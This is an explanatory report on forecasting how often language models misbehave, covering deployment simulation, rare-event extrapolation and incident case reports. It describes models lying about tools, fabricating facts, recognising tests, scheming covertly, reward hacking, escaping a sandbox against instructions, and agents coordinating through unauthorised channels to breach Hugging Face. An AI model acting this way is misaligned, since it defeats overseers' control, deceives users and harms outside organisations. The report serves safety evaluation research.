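Forecasts carry over to new domains much better when the forecaster has already seen the model respond to the same case. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The cases were patients who might have chronic kidney disease, moments in games of Werewolf (where players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf), and social science experiments whose results the model had to guess.

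For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, for example that the patient had the disease. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief *z*, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × log(z / (1 − z))

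where P is the probability that the model says yes. It resembles the formula from item response theory, with the model's belief in place of its ability. The model switches from mostly no to mostly yes at the belief where the right-hand side is zero, and β determines how sharply it switches. Suppose a model switches at a belief of 20%. If β is 3, it screens 83% of patients when its belief is 30%, and 8% when its belief is 10%. If β is 0.5, those figures are 57% and 40%, so knowing the belief hardly helps.

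Smolin and Wilder fitted these curves on most of the cases. For each remaining case, they used the model's three likelihood answers to predict its 13 decisions, and then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the forecasts ordered about 80% to 95% of case pairs correctly and explained 60% to 90% of the variation. Forecasts for the less capable models were much less accurate. The plotted curves for three of the models show why. Those of the weaker models are shallow and noisy, while those of stronger models come closer to a clean switch.

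In this first test, the researchers had seen the model make the same kind of decision in other cases. They made the task harder by changing how they presented the decision. A prompt could tell the model to screen if the chance of disease was at least one in three, state that a missed case was twice as bad as a needless test, or offer a bet that won two points if the patient was ill and lost one otherwise. All three imply the same cut-off for someone who wants the best average outcome. Weaker models often needed a higher estimated chance of disease to accept the bet than to follow the equivalent rule. In GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models the researchers examined in detail, such differences had largely disappeared.

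Smolin and Wilder then fitted the curves on two of these framings and predicted decisions in the third. They did the same with the three domains, and finally changed the framing and the domain at once. For the most capable models, the AUROC stayed close to 1, and the forecasts explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. Accuracy fell considerably more for weaker models.

These results are much better than the 2024 method's on unfamiliar tasks, but the problem was easier. Even in a new domain, the forecaster had the model's other answers about the same patient or player, so only the link between belief and decision had to carry over. The prompts also specified when the model should say yes, so a model that follows instructions consistently will be predictable. This probably explains much of the advantage of capable models. The results don't show that a model's decisions about patients would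 help predict how it treats pupils.

For the homework company, the more useful finding may be that some self-reports predict behaviour well. In the best models, the answer to a single question about probability gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive accuracy that all the other answers gave together. Blandfort and Pawar found almost no connection between models' self-reports and their conduct, but they had asked about general tendencies. In these experiments, the question and the decision concern the same case, the kind of match that Ajzen and Fishbein found necessary in people. A tutor's stated confidence in an answer might therefore help predict whether it will abandon that answer, although these experiments involved single decisions without pushback.

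A model's belief about a case can also change from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each of 30 cases per domain five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. Answers given after one piece of reasoning usually helped predict decisions made after another, but answers that followed the same reasoning as the decision generally predicted it better, sometimes by a large margin.

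## Forecasts checked against deployed models

Most researchers, like Blandfort and Pawar, have to score their forecasts against another test, because they can't see what a model does in real use. A developer with millions of users can instead compare a forecast with real behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI forecast how often new versions of ChatGPT's models would misbehave, then measured how often they did after release.

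### Old conversations, new replies

Their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps.

1. Take a random sample of users' recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages and delete everything after it.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any to the list.
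4. Have another model grade every reply for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies with that misbehaviour is the forecast, which the developer freezes.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's replies to real users, and compare the rates.

The homework company could do the same with last term's 500 disputes when its supplier updates the model. It would delete the old model's response to each pupil's challenge, let the new model respond, and count how often the new model concedes.

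Deployment simulation is a work-sample test with tasks taken from real use. It is not a track record, although it uses logs, because the logs supply only the situations and the new model produces the behaviour. Using real tasks avoids a problem with the scenarios GPT-5.5 invented for Blandfort and Pawar, which seldom recreated the pressure that had led models to misbehave.

The new model continues a conversation in which the old model wrote the earlier replies. In the homework case, it would have to defend the old model's answer, and perhaps an explanation it would never have written. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would adapt to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

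The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before answering. It excluded conversations with attached files and those from business customers, outside software that calls the models, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. The results therefore describe ordinary chat better than they describe a company's own product built on the models.

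### The two rival forecasts

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One was the *previous rate*, which assumes that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as the last one did in real use. Of the study's forecasts, this one relies most purely on a track record, although the record is the predecessor's.

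The other forecast came from *challenging prompts*, which OpenAI had collected from real conversations because earlier models had responded badly to them. OpenAI reports scores on these prompts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The prompts test the same behaviours as the simulation, but in unusually difficult situations. A score on them is somewhat like a trait score, because forecasting from it assumes that a model's behaviour on hard cases reflects its behaviour in general. But each type of forbidden content has its own score, so the study doesn't test a broad score for safety or honesty.

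Williams and colleagues turned these scores into rates by fitting a line for each type of content, relating the logarithm of earlier models' scores to the logarithm of their real rates. Each line used data from only three models, very few for estimating a slope and an intercept. For help with non-violent crime, the line predicted 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 11.4. A developer with data on more models could probably have got better forecasts from the same prompts.

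### Which way the rates moved

Before a release, a developer may mainly want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the challenging prompts in 27 cases, covering nine types of forbidden content at each of three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those, and the challenging prompts in seven.

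The 13 cases come from all three releases, and only four are from GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four of those right, and the challenging prompts got two. Three of the challenging prompts' six errors were on extremism. The prompts on that topic produced no violations from any of the models, so they predicted no change at each release, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation got nine of the ten remaining cases right and the challenging prompts got seven.

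The advantage disappears for smaller changes. In the other 14 cases, the simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine times. Across all nine types of content at the GPT-5.4 release, each method was right seven times. Small changes are hard to predict, and getting one wrong usually matters less.

### How close the rates were

Predicting the rate itself is harder. Williams and colleagues mostly measure this with a multiplicative error, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike:

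error = the larger of (predicted rate / real rate) and (real rate / predicted rate)

A forecast of 10 or 40 violations when the real number is 20 has a multiplicative error of 2. A rate of zero would make the error infinite, so the calculation adds half a case of misbehaviour to each count and one reply to the total. If there are no cases in 200,000 replies, the rate used is 0.25 per 100,000.

The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

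| Misbehaviour | Real rate | Simulation | Previous rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across all the releases and a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates on a logarithmic scale. Using the previous rate as the forecast does about as well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5 for both methods, and correlations of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous rate. The correlations are high mainly because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others. For example, ChatGPT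 fabricates facts far more often than it praises extremists.

The simulation was more accurate than the previous rate for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, barely more than half. Before they saw the results, Williams and colleagues had also registered a formal test of the average score. It penalises a forecast according to how improbable it made the observed counts:

penalty = −[K ln(p) + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

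where *p* is the predicted rate, *N* is the number of replies and *K* is the number with the misbehaviour. The simulation's average penalty was slightly worse than the previous rate's. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, chance would favour the simulation at least this much about two times in three.

A few misbehaviours largely determine this average, because being wrong by a factor of two adds 100 times as much to the penalty when a misbehaviour is 100 times as common. Fabricated facts, the most common of the 20, counted so heavily against the simulation that it would have had the better average without them. Lying about tools counted almost as heavily in its favour. Twenty misbehaviours in one release were therefore too few to show that the simulation is better, and the null result is not good evidence that it is worse.

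The simulation gave a better rate than the challenging prompts for six of nine types of content. The p-value was 0.047, but Williams and colleagues warn against treating this as confirmation, because they had corrected their data after seeing the results. One correction fixed an error in the challenging-prompt forecasts. The other changed the previous rate for fabricated facts from a mistyped 74 per 100,000 to about 268. The typing error had made the simulation look better than the previous rate on average.

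The team registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The figures above come from the second set. Williams and colleagues report in an appendix that the March forecasts did better than the previous rate for 11 of 20 misbehaviours and better than the challenging prompts for seven of nine, but neither advantage was statistically significant.

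### Why the old rate is hard to beat

Using the previous rate as the forecast introduces error only through real change between the two periods. If the new model behaves like the old one and users don't change their behavior, the forecast is almost perfect. Grader bias cancels out because the same graders produced both rates.

The simulation can be wrong even when the model hasn't changed. When Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.2 on its own conversations, they found harassment in 37.6 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 56.0. The simulation also underestimated the rate for GPT-5.4, predicting 36.5 when the real rate was 63.4. GPT-5.2's real rate was a much closer estimate for GPT-5.4 than the simulation's prediction.

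By contrast, the rate of lying about tools more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. No record of GPT-5.2 could have revealed this increase, but the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%.

In the theory, ρ is the correlation between old and new deviations. A new model version can sharply reduce ρ for some behaviours and leave it high for others.

This pattern also appears across releases. Williams and colleagues publish rates for nine types of forbidden content at each release. The average errors (geometric means) calculated from those rates are as follows.

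| New model | Simulation | Previous rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The last column also shows the average amount by which the real rates changed. The simulation was far better than the previous rate for GPT-5.1, when rates changed most, and clearly worse for GPT-5.2, when they changed least. Extremism rose about 18-fold at the GPT-5.1 release, but the previous rate's error was still 1.8 excluding extremism. These are only three releases from one developer, and the forecasts for the first two were retrospective.

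Williams and colleagues divided the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 by how much the real rate changed. The simulation was closer to the real rate than the previous rate was for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. OpenAI emphasises the first figure, reasoning that large changes matter most in a release decision.

That reasoning is fair, but the comparison favours the simulation. When a rate changes a lot, the previous rate is by definition far off, so the group of 11 contains exactly the cases where that baseline did badly. The developer also can't tell in advance which group a misbehaviour will fall into, because that would require already knowing much of what it wants to forecast.

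The theory suggests combining the two forecasts, which Williams and colleagues didn't test. On the published GPT-5.4 rates, a forecast halfway between them on a logarithmic scale would have had an average error of 1.74, hardly different from 1.75 for the simulation and 1.80 for the previous rate. Averaging helps when two forecasts make different mistakes, but these two were wrong in the same direction for most of the misbehaviours. A forecaster might do better by using the simulation only to estimate how much each rate will change, then applying that change to the previous rate.

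### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so the simulation predicted a drop almost to nothing when the rate in fact tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

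Yet calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the method's other purpose, finding problems nobody has thought to look for. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, so its rate in earlier models could not have predicted it. OpenAI also had no prompts designed to provoke it. When Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's release using conversations with GPT-5, their automated search found it. The GPT-5 conversations contained no calculator hacking, but they included the kinds of requests that led GPT-5.1 to do it.

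This is a single success in hindsight, with a fairly common behaviour. A similar search of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that none occurred more than about three times in 100,000 replies, on the assumption that their search would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. (Failures much rarer than this need other methods.)

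### Two sources of error

A simulated rate can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real one, or because users' conversations have changed. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes after GPT-5.4's release by running another simulation, in which GPT-5.4 replied to its own users' conversations instead of GPT-5.2's. That gives two ratios, which multiply to the full error:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / second simulation) × (second simulation / real rate)

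In the first ratio, the model and the test environment are the same and only the conversations differ, so it measures the effect of changed traffic. In the second, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so the gap comes from the test environment. The two errors can offset each other. If changed traffic makes a forecast 20% too low and the environment makes it 25% too high, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

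The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their software differed from the software that serves real users. They have since changed theirs. Old conversations predicted new ones better than the researchers had expected.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse old tasks, but the four models were closely related and part of the same product. Users may bring quite different requests to a much more capable model, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show how well the method would work after such a large gain in capability.

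The rate of the typical misbehaviour varied more between weeks within one model's release period than from one model to the next, but the biggest changes came with new models. OpenAI sometimes altered the models' standing instructions during a release period, so not all of the weekly variation came from users.

Some of it must also be chance. The GPT-5.1 sample averages about 50,000 conversations a week, so a misbehaviour that occurs five times in 100,000 replies would appear two or three times a week. Williams and colleagues still think it would have been better to use only the most recent conversations. The same advice applies to a raw track record. The homework company's logs from last month may predict next month better than logs from the whole year, if they contain enough disputes.

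### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model is an agent. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network hundreds of times before it finishes. By the time someone replays the task, the files have changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with its coding agent, Codex, and had GPT-5.5 take over the last part of each task. To make the simulated responses realistic, they gave GPT-5.4 the record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services.

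To test realism, a judge also based on GPT-5.4 compared the real ending of a task with a simulated one. Without the extra materials, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. With all of them, it did so in 49.5% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in the real records.

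The second check is more important than the first, because a judge may mistake a simulated ending for a real one even when it leaves out whatever leads an agent to misbehave. Matching rates are better evidence, although they concern a model whose behaviour on those tasks was already on record.

OpenAI used deployment simulation to compare GPT-5.5 with its predecessor, and estimated in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned on coding tasks, for example treating existing work as its own or changing code when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of these cases were minor, and serious ones made up 0.01% for both models. OpenAI presents these figures as a guide to its internal use, not to what customers will see. Williams and colleagues don't compare them with GPT-5.5's later behavior, so the evidence that deployment simulation predicts real rates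 comes entirely from chat.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers, who can't use ChatGPT's private logs, can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations, then compared how often the models misbehaved with how often they did so in real use.

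Forecasts based on WildChat's old public conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The old public conversations are therefore a usable but rough guide to how common a problem will be, and a weak guide for choosing between closely related models.

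Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. Predicted and real rates correlated at 0.65. When they ranked the five models on each misbehaviour by predicted rate and by real rate, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at similar rates in its replies to WildChat and in real use, although the people who wrote the WildChat conversations had never used that model.

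The forecasts were much worse for six misbehaviours connected with tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background. Multiplicative errors were about 37 times as large for these as for the others. WildChat contains little of that kind of work, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Public chat data is therefore likely to be of little use to a company forecasting the behaviour of an agent it deploys.

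External researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning. In Williams and colleagues' analysis, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error on deceptive behaviours from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Hiding it had a larger effect on judging whether a model had concealed its uncertainty, which is hard to tell from the reply alone.

Sheahan and Carroll also found some of the best evidence for a broad safety trait. They had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 ordinary user prompts from WildChat and used GPT-5.4 to flag any reply with anything wrong in it. They compared the results with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to provoke serious misconduct. The 11 models with both scores ranked in almost the same order on each, with a correlation of 0.97, quite unlike the results from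 the agent-safety tests that Li and Wang's teams compared.

One explanation is that the two scores measure the same general tendency. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation: common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, may dominate Petri's overall score, even though its designers built it to find rarer and more serious ones. Both scores also follow a similar trend over time, so a model's release date may account for part of the agreement. GPT-5.4 may also have judged other OpenAI models leniently. As with the teamwork scores, agreement between two broad averages doesn't show that either would predict how often a model gives in to pupils.

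### Tests that models recognise

Another possible advantage of deployment simulation over purpose-built tests is that models are less likely to recognise it as a test. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete records of its work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about how people oversee or grade the model.

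| Source of the replies | Judged to be a test | States that it is being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The simulation is close to real use by all three measures. Nearly every record from a purpose-built test was recognisable as a test, usually by its format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file with a typical test name. This included records from private tests that GPT-5.2 was unlikely to have seen in training.

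A model can recognise a test without thinking about it unprompted. GPT-5.2's copy identified almost all the mathematics problems as tests, but GPT-5.2 itself rarely reasoned about oversight while solving them. How often GPT-5.2 stated that it was being tested also varied widely across the tests of scheming. It never did so in 8 of the 15 tests in that row. The 26.80% comes almost entirely from one large test, in which a model can sabotage a safety evaluation and where the figure was 43.68%.

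These figures don't show how much awareness changes what a model does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In one experiment, OpenAI trained its o3 model not to scheme, and the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The company warns that some of the drop may be due to the model getting better at recognising tests.

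Trait-style evaluations of conduct may measure only how a model behaves when it can tell it is being tested. The scores will then be too favourable, but they may still rank models correctly if awareness improves every model's behaviour by the same amount. If some models react more strongly than others, the ranking will be wrong too, and a developer could raise a model's score without improving its conduct with users. The problem is smaller for capability tests, because a model that recognises a test still has to find the answer (though it could deliberately do badly).

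A work-sample test can have the same problem if its author writes the tasks from scratch. Williams and colleagues found that many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2's copy mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments, so the homework company's model may treat some real pupils as examiners. Replaying real disputes would at least reproduce that confusion as often as it occurs in real use.

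In the table's comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, but in a real forecast the new model continues its predecessor's and might notice that the earlier replies aren't its own. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are somewhat reassuring, because one of the 20 behaviours they covered was statements about being tested, and the simulation predicted 2.7 of these per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 2.2.

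### OpenAI's assessment of its own method

OpenAI developed the method, supplied the data, chose the list of misbehaviours and used its own models as graders. If a grader misses some kinds of deception, it will miss them in the simulation and in real use, and the forecast will still look accurate. The study therefore tests whether OpenAI can predict what its graders will flag. Earlier checks give some assurance that the graders are accurate, but OpenAI ran those checks too.

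The results are more credible because the team registered its hypotheses publicly, reported that the main one had failed, and disclosed two of its own mistakes. Secondhand accounts can leave out the failed comparison, however. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% and 54% success rates (12 and 7 out of 13) but doesn't mention the previous-rate baseline. No independent replication or detailed criticism of the study seems to have appeared, and a full replication would need another developer's private logs or access to OpenAI's.

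Later forecasts could provide more evidence, but the first ones, for GPT-5.5, can't be fairly compared with real use. OpenAI published these simulated rates in April 2026, calling its method experimental and warning of "sometimes significant biases". By July it had changed the method too much for a fair comparison, as it acknowledges in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

That card contains new forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family. OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so any bias they share cancels out. Simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave a median error of 1.2. This suggests that the test environment has become more realistic, but not that forecasts for a new model are equally accurate.

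The simulation predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. On the challenging prompts, failures in the same category fell slightly, from 5.6% for GPT-5.5 to 5.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The previous rate would predict no change. OpenAI could apply the same graders to GPT-5.6 Sol's real conversations to see which forecast was closest, if it leaves its method unchanged this time.

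## Case reports: rare failures and new conditions

Deployment simulation can estimate the rate of misbehaviour that occurs a few times in 100,000 replies. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in the simulation or the logs, so the forecaster will have no record of it.

### What a clean record proves

If a failure has a rate of *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when *p* is small. By the usual 95% standard, the highest rate still compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

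p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Suppose the homework company's model kept to its answer in all 500 of last term's disputes. The "same rate as last time" forecast would be zero lapses, but the true lapse rate could be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%, which would be 60 lapses in 10,000 disputes. If repeat disputes from the same pupils make the log equivalent to only 250 independent trials, the upper limit doubles to 1.2%.

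Very large logs have the same problem with rarer failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a log of 1 million (1 − e^(−0.1)), but a developer that serves 100 million conversations should expect about ten such failures. That number would matter if the model were giving out usable instructions for a weapon, though hardly at all if it were wrongly conceding points to pupils.

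### Forecasting beyond the sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from a small test by measuring probabilities instead of counting failures. With random sampling, a prompt that a model usually refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. The *elicitation probability* of a prompt is the chance that it produces a given behaviour. Two prompts that each got a refusal may have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion, a difference that does not show in a count of failures.

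Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. To forecast how extreme, Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods larger than any on record. Their formula amounts to

−ln(pₙ) = C × n^(−k)

where pₙ is the elicitation probability of the worst prompt to expect among *n*. They fit the constants C and k to the ten highest values in the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −ln(pₙ) by the same factor.

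In an invented example, the highest elicitation probability is 0.1% among 100 prompts and 1% among 1,000, so −ln(pₙ) falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the highest probability will be 4.6% among 10,000 prompts and 13% among 100,000. A developer who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would very probably have seen no failures.

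The main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large, although most of the probabilities were tiny. These forecasts concerned the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

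They also forecast a propensity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under many different standing instructions. From samples in which no instruction had led it to choose the misaligned answer, the method predicted how many instructions in a larger set would do so. It was off by an average factor of about 11. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest, was off by a factor of more than 10,000. Typical prompts are evidently a poor guide to the worst ones. (A model's choices in a quiz may also differ from what it does as an agent, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge.)

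The method assumes that the prompts in use come from the same population as the test prompts and differ only in number. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when attackers adapt to a model or users find new uses for it. Their largest forecasts covered 500,000 prompts, and they expect the same line to extend to billions but haven't shown it. If the danger lies in a kind of situation that the test left out, the ten highest values come from the wrong population. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 involved new situations of this kind.

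### A model that kept trying

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model built to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes several incidents. In one, staff had told the model to post its results only on an internal channel. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on a public website. The model's instructions conflicted, because the benchmark it was working on called for public submissions, but nobody had authorised it to break out of the sandbox.

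Neither the track record of earlier models nor OpenAI's existing evaluations had predicted the behaviour. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when something blocked them, which suggested that this one would too. The new condition was long, unattended work by a model that kept trying when blocked.

An act that is rare at each step can be common in long runs. If a model tries to get around a restriction in one step out of every 1,000, it will do so at least once in about 1% of ten-step tasks but in 63% of 1,000-step runs. An evaluator who gave it 100 of the short tasks would have a 37% chance of seeing no attempts. These figures assume a constant rate per step, which is probably too optimistic. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so a forecast from short tasks could be too low even after adjusting for length.

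OpenAI then built new evaluations from the failures it had seen, and reports that improving the model's results on them also made the model safer in use. That supports using work samples based on real incidents, but OpenAI gives no figures. It also replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new monitoring. The monitors caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only minor cases.

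OpenAI saw no serious circumvention in the first several weeks after it restored limited access, but it doesn't say how many long runs there were. That number affects how reassuring the result is. After 300 long runs without serious circumvention, for example, the true rate could still be 1 in 100.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

A day later, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious incident. While being tested for hacking ability, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

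Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

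This time the track record did contain warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's August technical report gives the sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| May 8 | One agent tried to reach the internet after a task required files it couldn't get | None at the time |
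| May 12–13 | Agents began leaving messages for one another | None at the time |
| May 26 | Agents gained internet access and used strangers' exposed Hugging Face credentials | Around this time, an internal team saw some of the messages and disallowed access |
| June 26 – July 4 | Agents in the hacking test took control of a shared software service | After an alert on June 27, on-call staff decided the test needn't stop |
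| July 5–7 | The service had failed under the agents' activity | OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the known routes and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Agents found new routes and set up another message board | None until July 19 |

Someone predicting on July 7 that the agents would repeat their earlier behaviour would have expected them to try again to contact one another and reach the internet. But the people who could have stopped the test didn't have that forecast. The leaders responsible for incident response hadn't recognised the significance of the messages, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The earlier events were less useful for predicting severity, because they hadn't included hundreds of agents attacking another company.

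Several conditions together made July different. Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents also had very large reasoning budgets, and those that reasoned for longer were more likely to use the board. Messages and impossible tasks had both appeared in May, but in July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the hacking test, some of them for days.

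Contact with other agents seems to have strongly affected whether an agent joined the attack. The 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6% of those launched. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began joined in. This resembles one of Mischel's "if ... then ..." patterns, although agents already looking for ways to cheat were more likely to find the board.

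The 3/n limit assumes that runs are independent, so it doesn't apply to agents that influence one another. Here, one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did. A thousand runs without misbehavior by isolated agents would put no limit on how often agents misbehave once they can communicate. Extreme-value forecasts from isolated prompts have the same weakness.

OpenAI created a test of its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure only after the incident. In preliminary experiments with this test, the rate of such behavior could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the software and standing instructions that customers get. A developer who had tested a model only in its customer version could therefore have judged it safe, then run it in a research setting where it was 100 times as likely to misbehave.

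### From small tendencies to rare events

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the models' training records and found that cheating had become more common in the runs that led to the incident. Attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems had also increased, and training had sometimes rewarded them. In one case, an agent copied the hidden program it was supposed to recreate and received full credit.

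Some people argue for measuring broad tendencies where no record exists. They think training makes a model dangerously power-seeking or manipulative by rewarding many smaller acts of the same sort, and that the model then relies on whatever worked before. The smaller acts are common enough to count, so evaluators can measure how often a model games a coding test or flatters a user who is wrong, and watch for changes long before a disaster happens. Supporters also expect that publishing the figures will put pressure on developers to reduce these tendencies, which would be useful even if the figures predicted disasters poorly.

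The main objection is that nobody has shown that such scores predict events like the Hugging Face intrusion. Apollo's precursor tests only weakly predicted scheming even in other tests, and a model that can tell it is being tested may hide the tendency. The tendency may also be too common to identify the dangerous models. OpenAI says that all current leading models find ways to earn rewards without doing the task as intended, yet very few are known to have attacked another company.

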